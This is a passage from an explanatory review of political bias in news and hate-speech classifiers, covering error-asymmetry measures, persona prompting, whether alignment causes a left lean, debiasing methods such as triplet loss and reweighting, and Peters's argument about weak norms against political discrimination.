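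One reason to doubt the directions is that the measure depends on how many articles come from each side. Suppose a topic has 300 left-wing and 100 right-wing articles, and a model gets 20% of each wrong. It makes 60 rightward errors and 20 leftward ones, for an asymmetry of +0.50, even though its error rate is the same for both sides. The change from elections to race could therefore come partly from a different mix of left-wing and right-wing articles.

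The definition of an error is also lopsided. Zhang and colleagues count a right-wing article labelled "center" as a leftward error, but they don't list a left-wing article labelled "center" as a rightward one. (They do list centre articles labelled "right", although they say they had removed centre articles from the test.) This can reverse the result. Suppose a model judges 100 articles from each side:

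| True leaning | Labelled centre | Labelled as the opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 40 | 5 |
| Right | 20 | 5 |

Counting every error gives 45 rightward and 25 leftward errors, an asymmetry of +0.29. Under the paper's definition, only 5 errors are rightward and 25 are leftward, so the asymmetry is −0.67.

Something like this may have happened with Gemini. Zhang and colleagues report that it misclassified left-wing articles most often and right-wing articles least often, and was the most likely of the four models to answer "center". All four models judged the same articles, so a measure that counted every article would have given Gemini the most rightward value, but its value is the most leftward on every topic. Either the measure left out the left-wing articles that Gemini moved to the centre, or the signs in the table are reversed.

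The differences between models are more reliable, because each model classified the same mix of articles. The types of error varied significantly among the four models on all five topics. Separate error rates for left-wing and right-wing articles would have avoided the other problems.

Models also disagree on articles that nobody has labelled. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 22,066 BBC and Guardian articles related to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, published from 2020 to 2024, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and a BERT model already trained to predict political leaning. DeepSeek consistently placed the coverage further left, while Gemini and BERT stayed closer to the centre. The prompt didn't define left, right or centre, so each model applied whatever meaning it had learned. Without labels, it's impossible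 to tell which model was wrong, but a researcher's conclusion about the BBC could depend on the choice of classifier.

### Political personas

An operator can also introduce a directional bias through the prompt. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had models answer the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented personas. They then had the models detect hate speech as the personas with the most extreme results.

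On a general collection of 10,000 posts, personas barely changed overall accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B was 78.0% accurate without a persona and averaged 78.3% with one. But it caught 83.5% of the hateful posts with left-libertarian personas and 73.8% with right-authoritarian ones, and its precision was slightly lower with the left-libertarian personas.

The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. They compared left-wing and right-wing personas with an odds ratio. For example, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 69.6% of the posts attacking liberals when it played left-wing personas and 51.0% when it played right-wing ones. The odds are 0.696 / 0.304 = 2.29 and 0.510 / 0.490 = 1.04, so the ratio is about 2.2. A ratio above 1 means that the left-wing personas flagged more:

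| Group under attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

With the smallest model, left-wing personas flagged more posts whichever side the posts attacked. With the two larger models, each side's personas were better at catching attacks on their own side. When Llama 3.1 70B played right-wing personas, it missed 49% of the hateful posts about liberals but only 24% of those about right-wingers. Civelli and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with model size, though three models from two families are too few to establish that.

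Every post in this test was hateful, so the odds ratios measure missed hate speech, not false positives. A persona that flagged every post would have scored perfectly. The comparison also has no result for a model without a persona, so it shows that a political instruction can bias a classifier, but not which way the classifier leans without one.

Debevc and colleagues found smaller effects in September 2026. They tested four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and four of Qwen 3, from 4 to 32 billion. Their 13,320 posts covered ten groups, including women, Muslims and white people, with 666 hateful and 666 non-hateful posts for each group. Each model classified posts without a persona, as a centrist, and as a member of each quadrant of the political compass. For each of these six conditions, they drew 300 combinations of instructions, context,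 persona wording and target group.

Personas changed the questionnaire results substantially. On an economic scale from −10 to +10, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 without a persona, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics and −7.42 as a Marxist. In hate speech detection, the average probability of a "hate" answer varied across personas and ideologies with a standard deviation of at most 0.13.

However, that average pools all ten groups. If a persona made a model stricter about attacks on one group and more lenient about attacks on another, the two changes would partly cancel out. Civelli and colleagues found such opposing changes in their larger models, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

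Debevc and colleagues call the persona effect modest compared with the differences between target groups. They measure those differences with the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random hateful post higher than a random harmless one. The AUC averaged 0.57 for posts about women and 0.69 for posts about LGBTQ+ people, where guessing would give 0.50. A gap of 0.12 in the AUC isn't directly comparable to a shift of 0.13 in a probability, so these figures don't show which effect is larger.

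The differences between groups still matter because they appear without any persona. Gemma 3 27B caught 96% of hateful posts about LGBTQ+ people with a precision of 0.59. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, it therefore wrongly flagged about 67% of the harmless ones (0.96 × 0.41 / 0.59). For posts about Christians, it caught 60% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged about 25% of the harmless ones. These are identity groups, not political sides, but if one side writes more of the harmless posts about LGBTQ+ people, more of its posts will be flagged by mistake.

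Personas reduced accuracy more in a second task, in which the models judged whether each of 30 debate topics was worded positively or negatively towards its subject. Left-wing personas lowered accuracy by an average of 9.9 points, right-wing personas by 11.1 and centrist personas by 2.6. The difference between left and right is too small to mean much with only 30 topics.

### Does alignment make a left-leaning bias inevitable?

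Alignment is the training that developers use to make a language model helpful, harmless and honest. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment, which are central concerns of the left. Honesty means following the evidence and expert consensus, which contradicts claims such as climate change denial that are more common on the far right. Developers don't give comparable weight to loyalty, authority or sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. Hagendorff therefore regards a left lean as a predictable result of alignment and objects to treating it as a defect.

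The argument better explains why such a tendency might be common than why it must occur, because much of its support consists of average differences between liberals and conservatives. Developers also have to decide what counts as harm. A developer who gave more weight to insults against religion or to the breakdown of communities would train a different model and could still call it harmless.

Even if the argument is right about a model's opinions, it doesn't justify classification errors. If a model labels an accurate right-leaning article unreliable, the label is false, so the goal of honesty is a reason to avoid the error. If one side publishes more false claims, such as climate change denial, honesty could justify flagging that side more often, but correct flags don't explain unequal error rates.

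Harmlessness could affect errors more directly by making a model more likely to flag borderline posts. This would produce more false positives for whichever side writes more of those posts, and that side could change with the topic.

The evidence on whether alignment causes directional errors is mixed. In favour of a link, Loru and colleagues found the same kind of error in three aligned models from different companies, and Hagendorff cites work by Rotaru and colleagues in which language models rated left-leaning outlets as more credible than right-leaning ones. Against it, Zhang and colleagues' error counts differ considerably between aligned models that judged the same articles. Alignment also isn't necessary for directional errors, since Feng and colleagues produced them in RoBERTa, which predates the widespread use of alignment training, by adding partisan text to its pretraining.

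Hagendorff also points to research suggesting that the left-leaning tendency appears during alignment, not pretraining. That research concerns the political views that models express, and a model's questionnaire answers don't reliably predict its errors as a classifier. A better test would give the same articles to a model before and after alignment and compare the false positive and false negative rates for each side. If alignment is responsible, the gap between left and right should appear or widen after alignment.

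## Can changes to training remove the bias?

Changes to training can make a classifier much more accurate on outlets that weren't in its training data. Baly and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on such outlets from 36.75% to 72.00%. But most of that gain came from giving the classifier information about the outlet, and higher accuracy doesn't show that the remaining errors fall evenly on left and right.

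The simplest change is to delete the clues to an article's source. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* tested this on the collection of real and fake news in which nearly every real article carries a Reuters marker. Removing the marker, the topic and date fields and 6,251 duplicate articles lowered F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights still left an F1 of 0.926. The differences in style are spread over thousands of ordinary word choices, so a list of banned words won't remove them. BERT also recognised most articles' outlets without the outlets' names.

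### Penalising recognition of the outlet

Adversarial adaptation adds a second classifier during training. The encoder, the part of the model that turns an article into a vector, passes that vector to both classifiers. One predicts the article's leaning and the other predicts its outlet. For each article, the encoder's training tries to minimise

*L*<sub>leaning</sub> − λ × *L*<sub>outlet</sub>

Each *L* is the cross-entropy loss introduced earlier, −ln(*q*). The outlet loss is subtracted, so the encoder's total falls when the outlet becomes harder to predict. The outlet classifier keeps learning to predict the outlet, so the two work against each other. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Baly and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 and got their best results at 0.7.

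Suppose the encoder could represent a Fox News article with either of two vectors. With the first, the classifiers give the correct leaning a probability of 0.9 and the correct outlet 0.8, so the total loss is 0.11 − 0.7 × 0.22 = −0.05. With the second, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1, and the total loss is 0.36 − 0.7 × 2.30 = −1.26. Training moves the encoder towards the second vector because its loss is lower, even though the correct leaning gets a lower probability.

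The method's goals conflict because an article's leaning helps identify its outlet. If there are 45 equally large outlets, 15 for each leaning, and each publishes only articles with its own leaning, a vector that reveals only the leaning narrows the possible outlets from 45 to 15. This lowers the best achievable outlet loss from ln 45 to ln 15, a drop of ln 3, or 1.10. Revealing the leaning also lowers the leaning loss by 1.10. The net benefit of keeping the leaning in the vector is therefore (1 − λ) × 1.10, which is 0.33 at λ = 0.7 and zero at λ = 1. If λ is greater than 1, the encoder would do better by discarding the leaning, which it is supposed to detect.

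### Information left after removal

The outlet classifier can also fail when information about the outlet is still there. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder to judge whether tweets were positive or negative while an adversary tried to predict the author's race. (The race labels were estimates based on location and dialect.) After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was 49.0% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, so the information about race appeared to have been completely removed.

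They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the encoder's vectors. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without an adversary, the figure was 64.5%. Adversarial training had removed some of the information about race, but it lowered accuracy on the main task by about three points.

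Stronger adversaries never removed the information completely, and no single setting worked best on every task. Using five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%. Raising λ to 5 made the sentiment classifier no better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the tweets whose writers' race could be consistently recovered contained rarer words, perhaps because training had adjusted those words less often. A newspaper's style also includes many rare words, such as the names of its regular columnists.

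Those tweets were an easier case than news, because positive and negative tweets came equally from both groups. When Elazar and Goldberg made race and sentiment correlate, the new classifier was still 60.6% accurate after adversarial training. In news, the link between outlet and leaning is much stronger, at about 97% in Baly and colleagues' data.

A developer can easily check whether an adapted encoder's vectors still contain information about the outlet by freezing the encoder and training a new classifier to predict the outlet from them. Finding such information wouldn't prove that the original classifier depends on the source, because a classifier doesn't necessarily use everything in its vectors. Baly and colleagues report this kind of test only for ordinary BERT, so it isn't clear how much outlet information their adapted version kept.

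### Three articles at a time

Baly and colleagues' other method, triplet loss, trains the encoder on groups of three articles before it learns to predict leaning. The anchor is any article. The positive example has the same leaning but comes from a different outlet, and the negative example has a different leaning but comes from the anchor's outlet. All three cover the same topic. If *D* is the distance between two vectors, the loss is

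max(*D*(anchor, positive) − *D*(anchor, negative) + ε, 0)

The margin ε is how much closer the positive example has to be.

For example, the anchor could be a right-leaning Fox News article about immigration and the positive example a right-leaning National Review article. The negative example could be a left-leaning guest column on the Fox News website. If the encoder groups articles by house style, the two Fox pieces might start 2 units apart, with the National Review article 5 units from the anchor. With a margin of 1, the loss is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. Training pulls the two right-leaning articles together and pushes the two Fox pieces apart. Once the National Review article is 2 units from the anchor and the guest column is 4, the sum is 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, so the loss is 0 and this triplet causes no further change. The encoder can't reach these distances by using house style, because the two Fox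 pieces share it.

But few outlets publish articles with different labels. In the whole dataset, only 3.11% of articles have a label that differs from their outlet's. If the same share holds for the media-based training set of 22,969 articles, that set contains only about 700 such exceptions. Every triplet needs at least one of them, because it includes two articles from the same outlet with different labels, and both can't match the outlet's label. Baly and colleagues used 35,017 triplets, so each exception would have appeared about 50 times on average. If a few columnists wrote many of the exceptions, the encoder could learn to recognise those columnists instead of political leaning.

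Both methods still helped on the 12 unseen outlets:

| Model and training | Accuracy | Macro F1 (out of 100) | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | 32.30% | 31.51 | 0.97 |
| LSTM, adversarial adaptation | 40.57% | 40.33 | 0.69 |
| LSTM, triplet loss | 46.42% | 45.44 | 0.62 |
| BERT, ordinary | 36.75% | 35.53 | 0.90 |
| BERT, adversarial adaptation | 46.22% | 43.87 | 0.59 |
| BERT, triplet loss | 51.41% | 48.26 | 0.51 |

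Left–right reversals, the most serious mistakes, fell the most. Ordinary BERT put about 27% of articles on the wrong side, compared with about 5% after adversarial adaptation and 2% after triplet loss. These figures come from the formula given earlier (MAE + accuracy − 1). Most of the remaining mistakes confused the centre with the left or right.

The improvement is less certain than it appears in the table, because Baly and colleagues trained each version only once and each of the 12 test outlets accounts for 8.3 points of accuracy. Adversarial adaptation raised BERT's accuracy by 9.5 points, little more than one outlet's share, and triplet loss raised it by 14.7. The LSTM's similar gains are some reassurance, but it was tested on the same outlets. Even the best of these scores is far below the 79.83% that ordinary BERT reached after training on other articles from the test outlets.

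### Results on other outlets

Hong, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Structure and Style*, show how much the choice of test outlets affects results. They rebuilt the dataset with equal numbers of articles from each side and made two test sets, each with 12 outlets that appeared neither in training nor in the other test set. Over 20 training runs, ordinary BERT's macro F1 averaged 0.42 on one test set and 0.51 on the other. Changing only the test outlets therefore shifted macro F1 by almost 0.10, while triplet loss had improved BERT's macro F1 by 0.13.

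Hong and colleagues' own model first encodes each sentence separately, then learns which sentences matter most and how the others support them. The idea is that the structure of an argument depends less on house style than the wording does. The model scored 0.48 on the harder test set, a gain of 0.06, and 0.52 on the easier one, a gain of only 0.01. The smaller gap between the two scores is encouraging, but Hong and colleagues didn't compare them with the model's performance on familiar outlets, so they didn't measure how much source dependence remained.

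Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *POLITICS*, built triplets from articles about the same news story rather than just the same topic. They object that two articles on the same topic can have almost nothing in common, such as one on Japan's economy and one on Indian troops, both filed under "Asia". In their triplets, the positive example shares the anchor's leaning and the negative example has the opposite one. All three can come from different outlets, so the method doesn't depend on the rare articles that depart from their outlet's leaning.

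This brings back the original problem, because the encoder could identify the negative example by its outlet's house style. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second triplet loss, in which the negative example is a different story from the anchor's own outlet. To reduce this loss, the encoder has to place reports of the same story from different outlets closer together than different stories from the same outlet. The two triplet losses each make up a quarter of the training objective, and predicting missing words makes up the other half.

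The resulting model, also called POLITICS, did well in a newer test. Volf and Simko trained models on nine datasets and tested them on Baly and colleagues' articles, where RoBERTa had an F1 of 48.4 and POLITICS had 61.4. The comparison is useful because POLITICS is RoBERTa with extra pretraining. But POLITICS had already learned from at least three of the test outlets (CNN, Daily Kos and Fox News), because that pretraining used articles from 11 outlets, sorted by leaning.

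Better evidence comes from texts that those 11 outlets didn't write. POLITICS scored 76.6 and RoBERTa 55.9 on descriptions of political podcasts, and 55.4 and 40.9 on politicians' tweets. Some of what POLITICS learned therefore applies beyond its training outlets. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the triplets from that of the extra two million political articles.

### Describing the outlet

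The largest gains came from giving the classifier information about the outlet. Baly and colleagues collected the profiles of up to 1,000 of each outlet's Twitter followers, converted each follower's self-description into a vector and averaged the vectors. They joined this average to the article's vector just before the final layer. They also tried using the outlet's Wikipedia page.

| Information given to BERT | Without outlet information | With Wikipedia page | With followers' descriptions |
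|---|---|---|---|
| No article | – | 41.86% | 62.69% |
| Article, ordinary training | 36.75% | 41.90% | 63.12% |
| Article, triplet loss | 51.41% | 49.75% | 72.00% |

A classifier using only followers' descriptions was right 62.69% of the time, 26 points above ordinary BERT, while the best result was 35 points above it. Adding the article text to the descriptions raised accuracy by less than half a point after ordinary training and by nine points after training with triplet loss, so triplet loss seems to have made the text more useful. Wikipedia was less helpful than the descriptions, and adding it to the model trained with triplet loss lowered accuracy slightly, though macro F1 rose.

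Kamal and colleagues combined Wikipedia with a second source, presidential debates. They trained Word2Vec, a program that learns a vector for each word from the words around it, on 478 speeches by Democrats and 389 by Republicans. For each article, they averaged the vectors of its topics and compressed the result from 300 numbers to 200. The classifier then received

[article, β × Wikipedia page, (1 − β) × debate topics]

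as one long vector. The weight β runs from 0, which removes the Wikipedia page, to 1, which removes the debate topics:

| β | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.4% | 57.0% | 73.0% | 68.5% | 64.7% |

The article alone gave 51.6%, so the debates did not help without Wikipedia. With both the debates and Wikipedia, accuracy reached 73.0%. Kamal and colleagues conclude that both sources matter, but the difference between settings is partly noise. At β = 1 the model has the same useful inputs as their separate model with only the article and the Wikipedia page, yet the separate model scored 68.5%. Between the extremes, β also controls less than it seems to, because the next layer can undo its effect with larger weights. β probably matters mainly because the model trained for only three passes through the data, at a low learning rate.

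The method failed in several other settings. Kamal and colleagues tried compressing the topics with an autoencoder, a network that learns to shrink its input and then reconstruct it. Accuracy was 58.7% at β = 0.5 and only 40.3% at β = 1, well below the accuracy with the article alone. With DistilBERT in place of BERT, adding the outside information lowered accuracy from 49.7% to 32.3%, although that model appears to have given every article the same label. Using the method with a different language model could therefore produce a worse classifier.

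### Is the outlet legitimate evidence?

Kamal and colleagues say that their approach mitigates algorithmic political bias, and it does improve accuracy on unseen outlets, which is how they define the problem. But an outlet's Wikipedia page may state its leaning in the opening sentence, and its followers may call themselves proud conservatives. A model that uses only this information could score about 97% on new outlets by identifying each outlet's leaning correctly, yet it could not distinguish a left-wing guest column from a right-wing editorial in the same outlet. The classifier depends on the source as much as before, but it now has information about sources that weren't in its training data.

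The reply is that people also use this kind of evidence, with good reason. Baly and colleagues argue that combining an accurate reading of the article with some information about its outlet gives a more complete picture. Verhoeven and colleagues note that moderators and readers may judge a publisher before they read an article, and that rating whole publishers takes far less computing than rating each article. If the aim is to label as many articles correctly as possible, ignoring the outlet discards useful information.

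That seems right for an aggregator that wants a rough label for each article, but it can mislabel articles that differ from their outlet's usual leaning. Suppose an outlet's description makes a right-leaning article nine times as likely as a left-leaning one, and the text of a guest column is four times as likely to come from the left. The odds are then 9 / 4 = 2.25 to 1 that the column leans right, so the classifier labels it "right". The reasoning about probabilities is sound, but these exceptions are the articles for which an outlet rating isn't enough.

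Descriptions of publishers are also least reliable in the cases where a platform most needs a classifier. Verhoeven and colleagues warn that judging publishers can fail when a publisher is unknown, ambiguous or changing. A new website has few followers and no Wikipedia page, and an old page may describe an outlet's former politics.

The argument for using the outlet is much weaker when the task is to judge reliability. In *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues compared outlet labels with labels for individual articles. Outlet labels were decent substitutes for an article's political leaning, but little better than chance for its credibility. A reliability classifier that relies on the outlet's reputation may therefore be wrong about many articles, even if it matches the outlet ratings perfectly.

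To measure how much a classifier relies on the description, a developer could pair one article with the descriptions of several outlets and count how often the label changes. Neither Baly and colleagues nor Kamal and colleagues report doing this.

### Did the errors become more even?

Neither paper gives error rates by political leaning, so their results don't show whether directional bias fell. The average signed error can't exceed the mean absolute error in size, so for BERT it was between −0.90 and +0.90 steps before the changes and between −0.29 and +0.29 with triplet loss and followers' descriptions. The largest possible bias is therefore smaller, but the actual bias could have grown if the original errors almost cancelled out and the remaining ones were all in the same direction.

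Ordinary BERT's accuracy and macro F1 were similar, at 36.75% and 35.53. The best version's were 72.00% and 64.29, and this wider gap suggests that it did noticeably worse on at least one category than on the others. It may have classified left and right equally well if the weak category was the centre, but if it was the left or the right, the more accurate classifier may also have a larger difference in performance between the two sides.

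### Giving some articles more weight

Reweighting aims at uneven errors directly, by making some training articles count more than others. It suits the earlier hypothetical example in which 60% of right-leaning training articles and 20% of left-leaning ones were unreliable, so the classifier treated leaning as a sign of unreliability. With equally many articles from each side, 40% are unreliable overall. These weights give both sides that same share:

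| Articles | Share of training set | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, unreliable | 30% | 0.67 | 20% |
| Right, reliable | 20% | 1.50 | 30% |
| Left, unreliable | 10% | 2.00 | 20% |
| Left, reliable | 40% | 0.75 | 30% |

Political leaning no longer predicts reliability, so the classifier has to use the headlines. It now flags every sensational headline, and its error rates are the same for left- and right-leaning sources.

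Accuracy drops by only one point, from 77% to 76%, but the false positive rate on the left rises from 0% to 20%. The scores are also no longer calibrated for each side. The classifier gives any article with a sensational headline a 70% chance of being unreliable, when the true figures in this example are 84% on the right and 47% on the left. As explained earlier, different base rates generally force a choice between equal error rates and calibrated scores.

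Reweighting works well here because headlines are equally informative on both sides. It would help less if the classifier found it harder to tell reliable from unreliable articles on one side, as seems to happen on the right in *misinfo-general*. It also can't add variety, since doubling the weight of articles from three outlets still leaves three outlets. Volf and Simko found that weights didn't stop their models from favouring left and right when centre texts were scarce, so they had to add centre texts until the categories were almost equal in size.

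Changing the data in other ways has similar limits. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* adjusted the data so that a reliability model wouldn't label all extreme-right websites unreliable. It measured fairness by comparing how often extreme-right and extreme-left sites were labeled "reliable". It concluded that the bias was unlikely to be fully removed, because political leaning and reliability were so strongly correlated in the data, and that making a model fairer often makes it perform worse.

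### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group has little influence. Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over θ the maximum over *g* of *L*<sub>g</sub>(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and *L*<sub>g</sub> is the average loss on group *g*. In practice, the algorithm raises the weight of the group with the highest average loss, updates the model and measures each group's loss again.

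The earlier classifier passed 93% of reliable centrist articles, 86% of left-leaning ones and 79% of right-leaning ones. With a mix of 60% centrist, 25% left-leaning and 15% right-leaning articles, its overall accuracy was 89%. If another version passed 85%, 84% and 83%, its overall accuracy on the same mix would fall to 84%. It would still be the better classifier when judged by its worst group's accuracy, because accuracy on right-leaning articles would rise by 4 points, even though accuracy on centrist articles would fall by 8. The method doesn't require equal error rates, but it often narrows the gap by lowering accuracy for the group that was doing best.

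Equal accuracy on the left and right can hide a directional bias, as an earlier example showed, so reliable and unreliable articles from each side should form separate groups. Using outlets as the groups wouldn't prevent source dependence, because a classifier that recognised every training outlet would do well on all of them.

*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) describes a setting in which the developer needs group labels during training but the model doesn't receive them afterwards. This suits a platform that will encounter unrated websites, but the training data still need ratings, and many unreliable outlets have no leaning label. Mislabelled articles are also a risk, because if one group contains many of them, its loss stays high whatever the model predicts, and the algorithm keeps giving them more weight.

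### Separate thresholds

A developer can also leave the trained model unchanged and adjust the score threshold for flagging an article as unreliable. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 14% of reliable left-leaning articles and 21% of reliable right-leaning ones. Raising the threshold for right-leaning articles until their false positive rate falls to 14% makes the two rates equal. However, the classifier then misses more unreliable right-leaning articles, and two articles with the same score can receive different labels.

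*Toward Fairness in Misinformation Detection Algorithms* (Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues, 2022) tested a related method, the Reject Option Classifier, on more than 100,000 news articles. It found political bias in several standard misinformation detectors and reduced it with this method, while accuracy stayed high. The method changes only uncertain decisions. For instance, when scores are between 0.4 and 0.6, it might pass right-leaning articles and flag left-leaning ones, which amounts to a flagging threshold of 0.6 for the right and 0.4 for the left. Of the methods discussed here, this one has the most direct evidence of reducing political bias in misinformation detection.

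To apply separate thresholds, a platform must know each article's leaning when it classifies the article. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) calls successful detection of ideology the first step in mitigating political bias. The platform can look up the leaning of a rated outlet, but for an unrated one it needs a second classifier to predict the leaning, and such classifiers are least accurate on unfamiliar outlets.

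Suppose that this second classifier correctly identifies the side of 70% of left-leaning and right-leaning articles. The right-leaning articles it mistakes for left-leaning ones get the lower threshold, which wrongly flags 21% of them. The left-leaning articles it mistakes for right-leaning ones get the higher threshold, which might wrongly flag 9% of them. The overall false positive rates are then 0.7 × 14% + 0.3 × 21% = 16.1% on the right and 0.7 × 14% + 0.3 × 9% = 12.5% on the left. About half of the original 7-point gap remains, now because of source dependence in the second classifier.

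## Why can the bias persist in systems that are in use?

Reweighting, separate thresholds and the other remedies only help if someone measures a classifier's errors separately for each political side and wants to reduce them. Peters argues that developers are less likely to do this for political bias than for racial or gender bias, because society disapproves of political bias less. But developers without prejudice can leave a bias in place too, by not recording political leanings, by testing against slanted labels or by retraining a classifier on its own decisions.

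### The argument from weak norms

Peters's argument has five steps:

1. Social norms against political bias are weaker, and cover fewer areas of life, than norms against racial and gender bias.
2. Political prejudice therefore has more influence on people's decisions, even where most people agree that politics should be irrelevant.
3. AI developers and managers have political views like everyone else, so some of this prejudice will affect how they label and select training data.
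4. Weak norms give them little reason to look for the effect, so they are less likely to notice it.
5. Algorithms can infer political leanings that people try to hide, so keeping quiet about politics protects people less than it used to.

Peters concludes that political bias in algorithms is more likely to arise than racial or gender bias, and harder to detect and remove. But Peters allows that racial and gender biases may be more common, more harmful and more urgent.

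Peters supports the first step by noting that democracies tolerate a lot of hostility between political opponents, with some reason, since hostility can get voters involved and demands for civility can silence marginalised groups. Hostility becomes a problem when it spreads to hiring, scholarships or peer review. In several surveys, many academics openly said they would be willing to discriminate against colleagues with opposing politics, and there was little outcry.

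### The scholarship experiment

Much of the evidence for the second step comes from the scholarship experiment mentioned earlier, which Iyengar and Westwood (2015) report in *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines*. They asked 1,021 American adults to choose which of two school-leavers should receive a scholarship. Some participants chose between the president of the Young Democrats and the president of the Young Republicans. The others chose between a white and a Black student, whom they could tell apart by name and one club. The researchers randomly assigned each student a grade average of either 3.5 or 4.0, the top mark.

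About 80% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans chose the student from their own party. In the race task, 73% of Black participants chose the Black student, and so did 56% of white participants. This table gives the estimated chance that participants chose the student from their own group:

| Grades of own group's student | Democrats | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 86% | 64% | 76% |
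| Equal | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Worse | 70% | 29% | 55% |

White participants mostly chose whoever had the better grades. Democrats usually chose the Democrat even when he had the worse grades. In the party task as a whole, grades had no statistically significant effect.

A choice between two people can make a mild preference look strong, because even a slight preference decides between otherwise equal candidates. The presidents of party youth clubs are also more committed than ordinary voters. But Iyengar and Westwood found the same pattern when money was at stake. In one game, participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger, and they gave 68 cents more to a stranger from their own party than to one from the other party. Whether they shared the stranger's race made no significant difference.

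The experiments are good evidence that party can influence Americans' decisions more than race does, but weaker evidence about why. Iyengar and Westwood consider the lack of egalitarian norms the most plausible explanation, but they didn't measure norms. They also mention that people choose their party, so others may blame them for it, and that the two parties are opponents almost by definition.

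### Do people accept political discrimination?

Shafranek (2020), in *Political Consequences of Partisan Prejudice*, tested the norm directly. A December 2016 survey gave Americans a story about a hiring manager who looks up an applicant online and discovers the applicant's party. In some versions the manager treats the applicant fairly. In others he rejects a well-qualified applicant from the other party or interviews a poorly qualified one from his own. Respondents rated his behaviour from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 7 (extremely appropriate). On average, they rated the unfair versions over three points lower than the fair ones.

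So a norm against political discrimination in hiring exists, at least in survey responses. The first step of the argument could still be true, because it only requires this norm to be weaker than the norm against racial discrimination, and Shafranek didn't ask about race. The ratings may also reflect a general belief in fair hiring.

Two other results support the claim that people overlook this kind of bias. Respondents judged discrimination less harshly when their own party was responsible, although the difference was small. They also found it harder to believe that someone from their own party would discriminate. A developer with the same tendency might check carefully for errors that hurt their own side and assume that errors against the other side are rare.

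In *Partisan Discrimination in Hiring*, Abel, Robbett and Stone (2024) asked 1,088 Democrats and Republicans the most they would pay to hire various workers, who had transcribed shopping receipts in an earlier experiment. Participants saw each worker's party, age, sex, race and education, and were paid more if they judged the worker's output correctly. They offered 7.5% less to workers from the other party than to those from their own. This is far below the 80% in the scholarship experiment, though the two measures aren't directly comparable.

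Afterwards, 38% of participants said that politics had been an important criterion, and their openness about this fits the idea that the norm is weak. These participants' average penalty was 17%, compared with less than 3% for the rest.

The penalty seems to have come largely from mistaken beliefs. Each party thought the other side's workers were about 7 percentage points less accurate, but the real difference was 4 points in the Republicans' favour and not statistically significant. The penalty didn't come from a wish to hurt opponents, because it was no larger when the worker would actually receive the wage. Similarly, an annotator who sincerely believes that the other side's websites are less accurate can mark them down without feeling any hostility. Showing annotators their own error rates for each side might change that, but a stronger norm against hostility might not.

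### From prejudice to a classifier's errors

None of these participants labelled data or built a classifier, so the third step needs separate evidence. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers each develop an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. They randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives, awareness and technical knowledge of AI ethics. Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who received it worked harder and responded more to incentives.

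That result supports the part of the argument about data and suggests that the engineers' private opinions matter less. But it concerns mathematics scores, and nobody appears to have run the same experiment with political texts.

Prejudice among annotators doesn't always produce slanted labels either. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that people outside the group a post was about rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than group members did, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. Knowing who the annotators are is therefore not enough to predict the direction of the error. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found cases in which annotators' disagreements balanced out, so the labels were neither too strict nor too lenient overall. Neither result concerns political leaning, but political biases might cancel out in the same way if a team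 had equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing annotators, though not if most of them came from one side.

Peters also recommends politically mixed teams, but expects them to be hard to assemble. People on the radical left may not want to work for companies that oppose unions and regulation, and conservatives may feel out of place in Silicon Valley. Members of a mixed team may also quarrel in a polarised country.

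The fourth step, that developers don't notice political bias, seems least convincing for classifiers that predict political leaning. Their developers regularly think about left and right, and AllSides uses reviewers from across the spectrum because it expects individual raters to be biased. The step is more plausible for classifiers that predict reliability or detect hate speech, because their categories don't include political leaning and a developer can finish the project without considering it.

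### Leanings that people hide

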